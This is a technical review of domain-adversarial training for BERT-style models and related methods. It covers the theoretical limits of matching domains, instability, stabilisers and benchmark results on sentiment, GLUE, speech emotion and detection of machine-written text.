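The task gradient and the reversed domain gradient both reach BERT through the same 768-dimensional CLS vector, so they can conflict. The word "sturdy" suggests both that a review is about a kettle and that the reviewer liked it. Removing the domain information from the CLS vector may weaken the sentiment information. The task loss counteracts this only as far as book reviews need the same feature, and they rarely use the word "sturdy".

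Vernikos and colleagues used the method for a different purpose than the shop. Their labelled examples already came from the task they cared about, and the unlabelled text came from another domain, such as news or medical papers. They wanted the adversarial signal to keep fine-tuning from specialising BERT too much, and reported gains on most of their tasks. When they removed the reversal, so that BERT learned to separate the domains instead of merging them, the domain loss was close to zero within the first pass over the data. Telling the domains apart is easy for BERT, so in any use of the method the proxy A-distance starts near its maximum of 2 and the encoder has to reduce it by a lot.

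### Matching the wrong examples

Even if the optimisation works perfectly, so that the source error is zero and the discriminator can only guess, the target error can be as high as 100%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with single-number inputs. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors on either domain, so $C = 0$.

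Suppose the encoder now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But the source positives are in the upper half and the target positives are in the lower half. At every point, any classifier is right about one domain and wrong about the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong. The encoder has raised $C$ from 0 to 1 while reducing the other two terms to zero.

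A better encoder for the same data also adds 1 to the source inputs, but replaces each target input $x$ with $2 - x$. The domains again match perfectly, and this time the positives from the two domains coincide. Both encoders have the same task loss and the same domain loss, so the objective does not favour the better one. Only target labels would distinguish them. Starting from a pretrained encoder probably makes the good match more likely, because it already places favourable reviews of books and kettles fairly close together, but the objective does not require them to stay close.

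### Different proportions of positive reviews

The match can also be impossible to get right. Suppose that 50% of the source reviews are positive and 80% of the target reviews are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that sees only the features predicts "positive" equally often in both. Call that share $q$. When a classifier labels a share $q$ of reviews positive and the true share is 0.5, it must be wrong on at least $|q - 0.5|$ of them. The same holds for 0.8 on the target, so

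$$R_S + R_T \ge |q - 0.5| + |q - 0.8| \ge 0.30$$

| Share predicted positive, $q$ | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |

Training on labelled source reviews pushes the classifier towards the first row. A perfect source classifier then gets at least 30% of the target reviews wrong, and better training does not help. For comparison, Du and colleagues' BERT got about 12% wrong across pairs of Amazon categories without adaptation. The labelled Amazon reviews in this benchmark are half positive in every category, so the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting this problem.

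Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in a paper on fairness, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Their two "domains" are groups of people, and requiring a classifier to give both groups positive decisions at the same rate corresponds to matching features. The classifier's error rates on the two groups must then add up to at least the difference between the shares of each group whose true label is positive. They expected the proof technique to carry over to domain adaptation.

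When the features match imperfectly, the classifier can predict "positive" on a share $q_S$ of source reviews and a different share $q_T$ of target reviews, and the lower bound on the combined error falls to $0.30 - |q_T - q_S|$. A 20-point gap between the shares lowers it to 0.10. Under prior shift, a discriminator that still succeeds some of the time can therefore be better for the target than one that has completely failed. Zhao and colleagues' own theorem describes this trade-off in terms of the distance between the feature distributions. Its bound is looser, at only about 0.04 for the 50% and 80% example when the features match exactly.

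Their experiments fit the argument. They trained small convolutional networks adversarially on pairs of three digit-image datasets in which the digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then drifted down while accuracy on the source kept improving. Longer training could have lowered target accuracy for other reasons, so this does not prove that the label proportions were responsible. A developer with no target labels could not see the peak and so would not know when to stop.

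### Correcting the proportions

Reweighting the source examples can remove the conflict. If the source has 50% positive reviews and the target has 80%, each positive source review should count $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times and each negative one $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times. The reweighted source then has the target's proportions, so matching its features to the target's no longer forces any errors.

The developer does not know the 80%, but Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, estimate the weights without target labels. Suppose that a classifier is right on 90% of positive and 90% of negative source reviews, and calls 74% of the target reviews positive. If it behaves the same way on the target, the weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ must satisfy

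$$0.45\,w_+ + 0.05\,w_- = 0.74, \qquad 0.05\,w_+ + 0.45\,w_- = 0.26$$

The coefficients are shares of all source reviews. For example, 45% are positive reviews classified correctly, and 5% are negative reviews misclassified as positive. Solving the equations gives the correct weights, $w_+ = 1.6$ and $w_- = 0.4$. With real data, Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve a constrained version of these equations because the direct solution is sensitive to noise.

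Adding the weights improved domain-adversarial training in their experiments, especially when the proportions differed greatly. The method assumes that positive reviews have the same features in both domains, and that negative reviews do too. This assumption fails in the example with the swapped halves, and a developer also cannot check it without target labels. So reweighting addresses prior shift, but the training can still match the wrong examples.

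### Other ways to match two domains

The conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) gives the discriminator the features multiplied by each of the task classifier's predicted probabilities, so that the discriminator compares the domains class by class. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the discriminator with a penalty on the distance between the average source and target features, computed after a transformation that lets the averages reflect the whole shape of each distribution. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between the two domains' feature covariances, which describe how the features vary together.

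MMD and CORAL avoid adversarial training between two networks, which several groups found hard to stabilise on BERT. They do not reliably perform better on the target domain, and *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from both MMD and adversarial training on frozen language-model features. Kaloga and Kodrasi keep adversarial training but use the task classifier as the discriminator, comparing how confident and varied its predictions are on the two domains.

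The label-proportion limit applies to any method that gives the two domains identical feature distributions, whether it uses MMD or a discriminator. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended Zhao and colleagues' theorem to CDAN and to tasks with more than two classes. The limit still applies when CDAN compares the domains class by class, because CDAN has no target labels and uses the classifier's predictions instead.

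## Why is domain-adversarial training unstable on BERT-style models?

Domain-adversarial training is unstable on BERT-style models because the encoder and the discriminator tend to undo each other's progress, and nothing in the objective keeps the target domain's classes apart. Small adversarial weights and extra loss terms help, but a developer without target labels cannot tell which settings worked. The word "unstable" covers both adversarial models whose results vary widely from seed to seed and those that do worse than the source-only baseline on almost every seed.

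### Losses on all 12 Amazon pairs

Karouzos and colleagues reported the clearest failure. They used the same four Amazon categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) and 12 pairs as Du and colleagues. Each category had 2,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, and 18,000 to 20,000 unlabelled ones. They trained the smaller BERT in four ways, with five runs per pair, and used the target labels only for the final test.

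Besides the source-only baseline, they trained a model that first continued its pretraining on unlabelled target reviews. The adversarial model started from those same domain-pretrained weights and then trained with gradient reversal. UDALM, the researchers' own method, started there too, but kept predicting hidden words in target reviews while it learned to classify source reviews:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

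Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and target reviews in a batch. With 4 source and 32 target reviews, classification got only a ninth of the weight.

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 89.93 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial | 87.68 | 1.53 |
| Continued pretraining | 90.78 | 0.67 |
| UDALM | 91.74 | 0.38 |

The adversarial model scored lower than the source-only model on every pair, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. That comparison favors the adversarial model, because the source-only model never saw the target text. The adversarial model also scored lower on every pair than the model with the same starting weights and ordinary fine-tuning, by an average of 3.1 points. With this much noise, five runs are too few to settle the result for any single pair, but lower scores on all 12 pairs are hard to attribute to chance.

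On the kitchen-to-electronics pair, the adversarial runs scored 1.2 points below the source-only model and had a smaller standard deviation (0.24 versus 0.34), so bad seeds do not explain the gap either.

Karouzos and colleagues put more effort into tuning the adversarial model than any other. They tried four settings of the adversarial weight, reported the best, and had to search again whenever the experiment changed, for example when they varied the amount of unlabelled target text. They did not need to do this for UDALM. However, they searched at only one learning rate, and Du and colleagues reported 90.12% on this benchmark with a different adversarial method, so better adversarial setups exist.

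Adversarial training brought the domains closer together. It lowered the proxy A-distance, which Karouzos and colleagues measured by training an SVM on BERT's CLS vectors. Continued pretraining lowered the distance about as much without a loss term for aligning the domains. UDALM, the most accurate method, barely lowered it compared with the source-only model. Source error predicted target error better than A-distance did, since methods with lower source error also had lower target error. The adversarial model had become worse at the task itself.

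Karouzos and colleagues cite four earlier works on the method's limits, but only one of them reports a failure on BERT. Chengyu Wang and colleagues (2020) found that BERT with adversarial training underperformed on three multi-domain text datasets. The other three are weaker support:

- Shah, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Duplicate Question Detection*, used a recurrent network, and adversarial training helped it. Between Stack Exchange forums it beat the best baseline by an average of 5.6%. Their complaint was about sensitivity to settings.
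- Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, worked on Amazon reviews with a network that had one hidden layer of 50 units. They list an adversarial result of 76.26%, taken from other researchers, against 76.14% for their source-only model. Adding an adversarial loss to their own method did not help.
- Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, gave a theoretical reason for expecting trouble, which concerns vanishing gradients.

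### A collapse to random guessing

Another adversarial scheme failed much more badly on BERT. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for image networks. The scheme fine-tunes an encoder and a classifier on source data and freezes both. It then trains a copy of the encoder on unlabelled target data until a discriminator cannot distinguish the copy's target features from the frozen encoder's source features.

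In *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Ryu and Lee (2020) report that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when they applied this to BERT, though they give no figures. They attribute the drop to the copy forgetting the task, since its training no longer involved any class labels. Tzeng and colleagues had started the copy from the source model's weights to prevent a degenerate solution, which worked for their image networks but not for BERT.

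Ryu and Lee's remedy was distillation, which required the copy to match the frozen model's predictions on source reviews while it learned to fool the discriminator. They softened these predictions by dividing the classifier's scores by a temperature. If the score for "positive" is 4 higher than the score for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 98% at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 20. The softened targets preserve the ranking of the classes but constrain the encoder less.

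They tested all 30 transfer directions among six review collections (the four Amazon categories plus airline and film reviews), using five seeds. They also ran ordinary gradient reversal. Splitting their results by type of pair shows where gradient reversal hurt performance.

| Pairs | Source-only | Gradient reversal | Copied encoder with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 between Amazon categories | 85.9 | 84.4 | 86.5 |
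| 18 involving airline or film reviews | 81.6 | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| All 30 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.9 |

Gradient reversal did worse than source-only training on 11 of the 12 Amazon pairs, much as it did for Karouzos and colleagues. On the other 18 pairs, it did better on eight and worse on ten, and the two methods tied on average. BERT already transfers well between Amazon categories, so matching the domains has less to add there and can still make transfer worse. Ryu and Lee also found that gradient reversal scored lower overall than source-only training, with 81.3 against 81.9 for DistilBERT and 85.7 against 86.8 for RoBERTa.

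These comparisons are biased towards distillation. The gradient-reversal runs used a learning rate five times higher than Ryu and Lee's own adaptation step, which also clipped large gradients. The 84.9 came from the best of six temperatures, chosen by their scores on target reviews, and the other five gave 84.1 to 84.5.

Distillation did not remove the instability entirely. When the model was adapted from airline to film reviews, accuracy averaged 66% to 70% at five of the six temperatures, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points. Some of those runs had probably collapsed.

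### When the discriminator wins too easily

Vernikos and colleagues found that BERT can learn to separate two domains almost perfectly within one pass over the data. A discriminator that good gives the encoder almost nothing to learn from. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Residual Transform Networks* (2018) derives the problem from the best possible discriminator, which gives a feature vector $z$ the source probability

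$$D^*(z) = \frac{p_S(z)}{p_S(z)+p_T(z)}$$

Where the two domains' features do not overlap, this is exactly 1 or 0, and small movements of the features do not change it.

If the discriminator gives probability $p$ to the wrong domain for a review, the gradient of its loss with respect to its own score has size $p$. Gradient reversal passes this back to the encoder, multiplied by the adversarial weight. Tzeng and colleagues describe two alternatives. One trains the encoder on inverted domain labels, and the other, the confusion loss, trains it to bring the discriminator's output to 50%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a review's score, with positive numbers for a push towards the wrong domain.

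| Probability given to the wrong domain, $p$ | Gradient reversal, $p$ | Inverted labels, $1-p$ | Confusion loss, $0.5-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

Gradient reversal gives the encoder its largest gradients on reviews that the discriminator already misclassifies, and almost none on reviews it classifies correctly. Inverted labels do the opposite, so they give the encoder a strong signal early in training. Of the three objectives, only the confusion loss stops changing the encoder once the discriminator gives both domains equal probability.

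Shen and colleagues replace the domain loss with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of features would have to move to coincide with the other. Suppose that every source feature is at 0 and every target feature is at $d$. A perfect discriminator separates them equally well at $d = 10$ and at $d = 0.1$, so its loss is the same even though the domains are much closer at 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is $|d|$, which has the same slope at both points. To estimate this distance, a network called a critic scores each example and is trained to maximize the difference between the two domains' average scores, under a penalty that limits how steeply the score can change.

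Shah and colleagues compared the two losses in their recurrent network. After tuning, the losses performed almost identically (0.795 for Wasserstein and 0.791 for the ordinary discriminator, where 1 is perfect), but the variance of the Wasserstein scores across different settings was 17 times lower.

Vanishing gradients cannot explain Karouzos and colleagues' result, however. An encoder that gets no gradient from the discriminator is only fine-tuned on the source domain, so it should be as accurate as an ordinary model fine-tuned from the same weights. Their adversarial model was 3.1 points less accurate, and its representations of the domains had moved closer together, so the adversarial gradient must have reached the encoder.

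### Does the encoder just flip the domain labels?

Karouzos and colleagues propose another cause, label flipping, in which the encoder swaps the two domains' features. They say only extensive tuning relieved it, but do not report how often it happened or how long it lasted.

If a discriminator is wrong 95% of the time, reversing its answers would make it right 95% of the time, so a freshly trained classifier would give a proxy A-distance of about 1.8, close to the maximum. The domain loss would also be well above the 0.69 expected from random guessing, reaching about 3.0 if the discriminator gives 95% probability to the wrong domain each time. But such a large loss should also give the discriminator a large gradient, so its own updates should correct it.

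A model with two numbers shows what happens next. Let every source review have the feature $-a$ and every target review the feature $a$, and let the discriminator compute the probability of "target" as $\sigma(uz)$, as in the earlier example of gradient reversal. With equal learning rates, an adversarial weight of 1 and very small steps, the two numbers change as follows:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\,\sigma(-ua), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -u\,\sigma(-ua)$$

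The factor $\sigma(-ua)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong domain. Multiplying the first equation by $u$ and the second by $a$ and adding the results gives zero, so $u^2 + a^2$ is constant. The only equilibrium is $u = a = 0$, where the domains coincide and the discriminator does no better than chance. Training that starts anywhere else circles this point and never reaches it.

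Starting from $u = 2$ and $a = 1$, the encoder shrinks $a$ until the domains coincide. By then $u$ has grown to about 2.2, so the encoder pushes $a$ below zero and the domains swap sides. The discriminator is now wrong, assigning up to 92% probability to the wrong domain. Its updates then drive $u$ down through zero, after which it is right again and the cycle repeats with the signs reversed. Because $u$ and $a$ move fastest when the discriminator is most wrong, it is wrong only about 15% of the time.

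Label flipping in this model is therefore a brief phase of an oscillation, and training cannot settle there. Tzeng and colleagues describe a similar oscillation for inverted labels when both domains' features are moving, because the discriminator can flip the sign of its prediction once the encoder has succeeded. If both networks update at the same time, each finite step increases $u^2 + a^2$ slightly, so the swings grow.

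A real flip could last longer if the discriminator learns slowly. Karouzos and colleagues used a variant of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001, and Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. A discriminator weight of 0.02, a typical starting size, would therefore need about 2,000 steps to reach zero. Meanwhile, small changes to BERT's 110 million weights could together move the CLS vector a long way. In a short run, a slow oscillation could look like a permanent flip. A higher learning rate for the discriminator should shorten the flip, but this prediction comes from the simple model, and none of these studies tested it.

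Even so, flipping cannot explain the reported adversarial model's 3.1-point loss of accuracy. Flipped domains are still separable, so the A-distance measured with the SVM would have been large, but it was reduced. Karouzos and colleagues had apparently tuned the flipping away by then, and the loss remained.

### Tuning without target labels

The adversarial weight that works for BERT is far smaller than in the original recipe, where the weight rises to 1. Karouzos and colleagues settled on 0.01. Long, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, kept the rising schedule but replaced the 10 in its exponent with values from 0.05 to 0.2, so the weight ended between about 0.025 and 0.1. Zou, Yang and Wu (2021), in *Unsupervised Energy-based Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Cross-domain Text Classification*, found that the accuracy of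 an adversarially trained RoBERTa fluctuated as they increased the weight, then dropped once the weight passed 0.5.

The learning rate matters as well as the weight. Long and colleagues found that their adversarial BERT was sensitive to it and that the model's target accuracy kept falling as training went on. On Amazon reviews sorted into positive, negative and neutral, the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs averaged 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the source-only BERT. On the easier two-way benchmark, the figures were 1.3 and 0.6. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than the source-only model's in both cases, so the instability here was in how much results varied between runs.

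With a few hundred labelled target reviews, one could find the best weight and stopping point, but unsupervised adaptation assumes there are none. Researchers have often used target labels anyway. Shah and colleagues tuned on a labelled development set from the target forum, and Ruder and Plank's Amazon experiments used 200 labelled target reviews for validation. Results obtained this way show what the method can do in favourable conditions, and a shop without labels may get worse results.

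The signals that need no target labels are poor substitutes:

- Accuracy on held-out source reviews says little about the target. Zhao and colleagues' digit networks kept improving on the source while they got worse on the target, and Long and colleagues note how hard it is to reach low error on both domains at once.
- A domain loss near 0.69 is the same whether the encoder has matched favourable reviews with favourable ones or with unfavourable ones.

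UDALM has a better signal for when to stop training, because its masked-word loss is computed on target text. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped at the lowest combined loss, accuracy averaged 91.74%, about the same as after a fixed ten passes. Stopping at the lowest source loss gave 91.30%, so even the wrong criterion lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

### Matching domains by mixing up classes

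A large encoder can match two domains in many ways, most of them useless. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shu and colleagues (2018) for the point that matching feature distributions only weakly constrains a high-capacity encoder. Zou and colleagues attribute unstable accuracy on target text to this weak constraint.

Two-dimensional plots of BERT's features fit this account. In Karouzos and colleagues' plots for DVD and kitchen reviews, adversarial training packed source and target reviews tightly together, especially the positive ones, but distorted the arrangement of the features. These plots are only suggestive, because plotting features in two dimensions also distorts distances. The rise in source error also suggests a simpler cause. An encoder that had only matched the wrong classes could have stayed accurate on the source, so one that gets worse on both domains is probably losing sentiment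 information as it removes domain information.

Speech models provide a useful test because researchers can freeze the large network. Kaloga and Kodrasi adapted emotion recognisers between recordings in English, French, Italian and German. They froze HuBERT, a pretrained speech transformer, and trained only a small network on its features, with a few layers of 64 or 128 units. They chose all settings using only source data and ran three seeds. The table gives the average change in percentage points relative to the unadapted model.

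| Shift | Gradient reversal | CDAN | Discriminator-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between English emotion collections (6 transfers) | −0.1 | +2.1 | +7.3 |
| Between languages (12 transfers) | −8.2 | −0.2 | +5.0 |
| Added noise, emotion (7 collections) | −1.2 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Added noise, Parkinson's disease (1 collection) | +10.2 | +10.7 | +14.6 |

Gradient reversal scored below the unadapted model in 10 of 12 transfers between languages. From French to German, it cut the score from 51.3 to 25.7, not far above the 17 expected from guessing among six emotions. Variation between seeds explains little of this, since the standard deviation averaged 3.4 points for gradient reversal, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the other two methods.

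HuBERT's weights never changed, so the method can fail without damage to a large pretrained encoder. A small trainable network is apparently enough to mix up the classes. The results for CDAN support this reading. CDAN gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions as well as the features, and comparing the domains class by class in this way removed nearly all of the average loss between languages. However, CDAN also used a different schedule for the adversarial weight, which may account for part of the difference.

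### Proposed stabilisers

The discriminator-free method does better partly because its loss directly penalises useless target features. The loss uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, of the classifier's predictions for a batch, with one row per example and one column per class. For four examples and two classes, the norm is 2.83 if the predictions are confident and evenly divided between the classes, 2.0 if all four examples are confidently assigned to the same class, and 1.41 if every prediction is 50–50. The encoder is trained to raise the target's norm to the source's, so it cannot minimise the loss by mapping all target examples to one point.

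The method still performed worse than the unadapted model in four of the 12 transfers between languages. The norm is also highest when predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so it may push predictions in the wrong direction when the target classes are imbalanced.

Zou and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild source features well and target features badly, while the encoder learns to produce target features that the autoencoder can rebuild. The adversarial signal moves only the target features, and the labelled source reviews keep the source features in place. Once the adversarial weight passed 0.01, accuracy levelled off instead of fluctuating.

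Long and colleagues replaced gradient reversal with perturbations that shift each review's word vectors in the direction that most confuses a domain classifier. They then trained BERT to produce similar features for the original and perturbed versions of a review, and distinct features for different reviews from the same domain. The second requirement stops the features from collapsing. A cruder version that masks words typical of one domain, such as "battery" for electronics, came within 1.5 points of the full method on the three-way task.

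| Stabiliser | Model and test | Source-only | Gradient reversal | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | BERT, 30 pairs | 83.3 | 82.7 | 84.9 |
| Autoencoder | RoBERTa, 12 Amazon pairs | 82.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Contrast with perturbed reviews | BERT, 12 Amazon pairs | 88.7 | 88.9 | 90.5 |
| Contrast with perturbed reviews | BERT, 12 three-way pairs | 60.7 | 61.6 | 66.7 |

Each group trained the plain adversarial baseline that it compared with its own method, so the gains over gradient reversal may partly reflect less careful training of the baseline. The source-only results are a better check, and they point to a problem with the autoencoder result. Ryu and Lee's source-only RoBERTa averaged 88.5% on the same 12 pairs of Amazon categories, 5.5 points above Zou and colleagues' source-only model and 2 points above their stabilised one. The two groups used different test reviews,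 and Zou and colleagues counted three-star reviews as negative, but a gap that large suggests their baseline was weak.

Among the methods that started from a strong source-only BERT, the one from Long and colleagues gained 1.7 points on the Amazon pairs, with an average standard deviation of 0.4. UDALM gained 1.8 points with the same average standard deviation, without a discriminator or a search for an adversarial weight.

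## When does domain-adversarial training help a pretrained transformer?

Domain-adversarial training helps a pretrained transformer most consistently when it follows or accompanies another objective, such as further pretraining on target-domain text or a loss that keeps unlike examples apart. On its own, it has usually changed a fine-tuned transformer's score by a point or less in either direction, and has sometimes lowered it by much more. Some of the reported gains come from experiments in which the training and test data share a domain.

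### After further training on reviews

Du and colleagues tested BERT on the 12 Amazon pairs with and without gradient reversal. They started either from the released weights or from weights they had trained further to predict masked words and distinguish product categories, a stage they call post-training. The table gives average accuracy on the target.

| Starting weights | Source-only fine-tuning | With gradient reversal |
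|---|---|---|
| Released BERT | 88.25 | 88.56 |
| BERT after post-training | 89.37 | 90.12 |

Gradient reversal raised accuracy by 0.31 points with the released BERT weights, improving 10 of the 12 pairs, and by 0.75 points with the post-trained weights, improving 11. Most of the total gain of 1.87 points came from post-training.

Du and colleagues do not report how much their runs varied. They used five-fold cross-validation, so each score should average five models. Suppose their runs varied as much as those of Long and colleagues on the same benchmark, where the standard deviation was 1.3 points for adversarial BERT and 0.6 for source-only BERT. The standard error of the average difference would then be about

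$$\sqrt{\frac{1.3^2 + 0.6^2}{12 \times 5}} \approx 0.18$$

points. The gain of 0.75 is four times that, and the gain of 0.31 is less than twice. The real error is probably larger, because the five folds share most of their training reviews.

The benefit also depended on long post-training. In transfer from electronics to kitchen appliances, post-training for fewer than 5,000 steps made little difference, with or without gradient reversal. Gradient reversal clearly outperformed source-only fine-tuning only after that point. The full 10,000 steps took about five hours on one GPU.

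Du and colleagues train BERT to tell categories apart before using gradient reversal, which tries to merge them. They argue that this training exposes more domain information to the discriminator, which gradient reversal can then remove. They tested this on the three pairs with books as the target by leaving out one post-training task at a time. Gradient reversal averaged 89.25% after both tasks. Without the category task it averaged 88.55%, lower than the 88.87% from both tasks without gradient reversal.

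The category task may explain part of the disagreement with Karouzos and colleagues, whose adversarial BERT lost 3.1 points after post-training on hidden words alone. However, Du and colleagues did not run hidden-word training without gradient reversal, so their results cannot show whether adversarial training did harm in that setting.

### As a regulariser

Vernikos and colleagues used gradient reversal to limit specialisation during fine-tuning. They paired each of four GLUE tasks with five unlabelled collections of 120,000 texts: news, electronics reviews, European Parliament proceedings, medical papers and mathematics questions. For each pairing they tried four adversarial weights, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and averaged five runs.

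Vernikos and colleagues chose the weights on the same validation sets whose scores they report, which inflates the gains. Each task had 20 combinations of collection and weight, and the best of 20 averages will look good even if the method does nothing. If single runs have a standard deviation $s$, an average of five runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{5}$, and the best of 20 such averages lies about $1.87\,s/\sqrt{5}$ above the typical one. The last column of the table shows this margin, calculated from the spreads they report. Gains are in points over ordinary fine-tuning.

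| Task | Hidden-word loss | Vocabulary shared with Wikipedia | Average gain over five collections | Best gain | Gain expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2.17 | 38.3% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| MRPC | 2.37 | 34.0% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 2.53 | 24.0% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.39 | 26.1% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

MRPC, the paraphrase task, is the only one where the best gain is well above what chance would produce. Results were similar for XLNet, another pretrained transformer, with average gains of 0.8 points on MRPC, 0.6 on SST-2 and 0.2 on RTE.

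Vernikos and colleagues trained a version without gradient reversal, so that BERT learned to tell the domains apart. With news as the extra text, this version scored 86.7% on MRPC, compared with 85.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 87.5% with gradient reversal. On CoLA the three scores were 56.5, 55.5 and 57.3. More than half of the gain on each task therefore appeared under the opposite objective, so much of it probably came from the extra text or the search over weights rather than from confusing a discriminator.

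Vernikos and colleagues conclude that domain-adversarial training helps more when the task's text is further from BERT's pretraining corpus. They measure distance by BERT's loss when it predicts hidden words in the task's text, and by how much vocabulary the text shares with Wikipedia. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, the gain rises with the loss, which fits their conclusion. SST-2 contradicts it, with by far the highest loss but the smallest relative gain (0.7%, compared with 3.2% for CoLA). They attribute the high loss partly to SST-2's short sentences, which give BERT little context. But SST-2 also shares less vocabulary with Wikipedia than MRPC does, which sentence length cannot explain. Four tasks are also too few to establish a trend.

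### Detecting machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text faces a new domain whenever a developer releases a new language model. *EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) treated each text generator as a domain. The researchers trained RoBERTa to separate human news articles from articles by five generators, then tested it on a sixth generator not used in training. They also trained a discriminator to identify which of the five generators had produced an article, and trained RoBERTa to prevent this.

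They combined gradient reversal with a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss makes an article's features similar to those of a copy with some words swapped for synonyms, and different from those of other articles. Removing each part in turn gave the AUROC scores below for three generators.

| Training | CTRL | GROVER | XLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.902 | 0.895 | 0.970 |
| Gradient reversal only | 0.763 | 0.883 | 0.932 |
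| Contrastive loss only | 0.948 | 0.814 | 0.968 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.980 |

Gradient reversal alone did worse than plain training on all three generators, but adding it to the contrastive loss improved results on all three. Long and colleagues found a similar pattern on Amazon reviews.

The pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, a nearly identical plain model scores 0.864 on XLM instead of 0.970, a difference larger than most effects in the table. On GPT-2, the plain model beats the full method, 0.995 to 0.940.

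Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the full method on newer models, training on each combination of five of the six older generators. On average it caught 58% of GPT-4's articles, compared with 33% for plain training, and 41% of Claude's, compared with 37%. Results varied widely with the choice of generators, with a standard deviation of 37 points for GPT-4. These figures do not establish better detection, because they cover only machine-written articles, and a detector can catch more of those by flagging more of everything, including human writing.

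Abassy, Elozeiri and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-DetectAIve*, report a gain from gradient reversal without a second loss. Their RoBERTa classified text into four classes, including human-written and machine-polished human-written text. The text came from six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and student essays, and the discriminator predicted the source. Macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, rose from 94.65 to 96.06, and accuracy from 94.62% to 95.24%.

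The training and test texts came from the same six sources, so the result shows at most better regularisation, not transfer to a new domain. DeBERTa reached 95.71% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, higher than RoBERTa with adversarial training. When Abassy and colleagues tested their system on two datasets from outside the six sources, its macro F1 fell to 66.6 and 55.0. They did not compare adversarial and ordinary training on these datasets, where the adversarial method should matter most.

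### Strong baselines with little left to gain

A transformer trained on several source domains may already generalise well enough that domain-adversarial training adds nothing. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, trained on three Amazon categories and tested on the fourth. They did the same for rumour detection, training on tweets about four news events and testing on a fifth. Their main model was DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with six layers instead of 12. They attached the domain discriminator to either the top layer or a lower one, and repeated the tests with the full BERT.

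| Model | Layer with the discriminator | Amazon accuracy | Rumour F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 5 seeds | None | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| DistilBERT, 5 seeds | 6 | 89.3 | 61.4 |
| DistilBERT, 5 seeds | 3 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| BERT, 3 seeds | None | 91.0 | 63.3 |
| BERT, 3 seeds | 12 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| BERT, 3 seeds | 4 | 90.8 | 62.8 |

Seven of the eight adversarial scores are below the matching baseline, though none by more than 0.9 points. Scores on individual news events changed much more. On tweets about the Germanwings crash, BERT's F1 was 68.3 without a discriminator, 62.5 with one on layer 12 and 71.0 with one on layer 4. These differences are hard to interpret because the results come from three seeds with no reported spread.

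Wright and Augenstein found that averaging the predictions of several models helped more than gradient reversal. They trained one DistilBERT for each source domain and a shared one for all the domains, then averaged their outputs, which scored 89.9 on Amazon reviews and 64.1 on rumours.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested a milder shift with far more data. They trained a DistilBERT on about 245,000 Amazon reviews and tested whether 268,761 unlabelled reviews by new customers could help it predict those customers' star ratings. The benchmark measures accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so a good average cannot hide poor accuracy for some customers. Source-only training scored 54.2% and adversarial training scored 53.3%.

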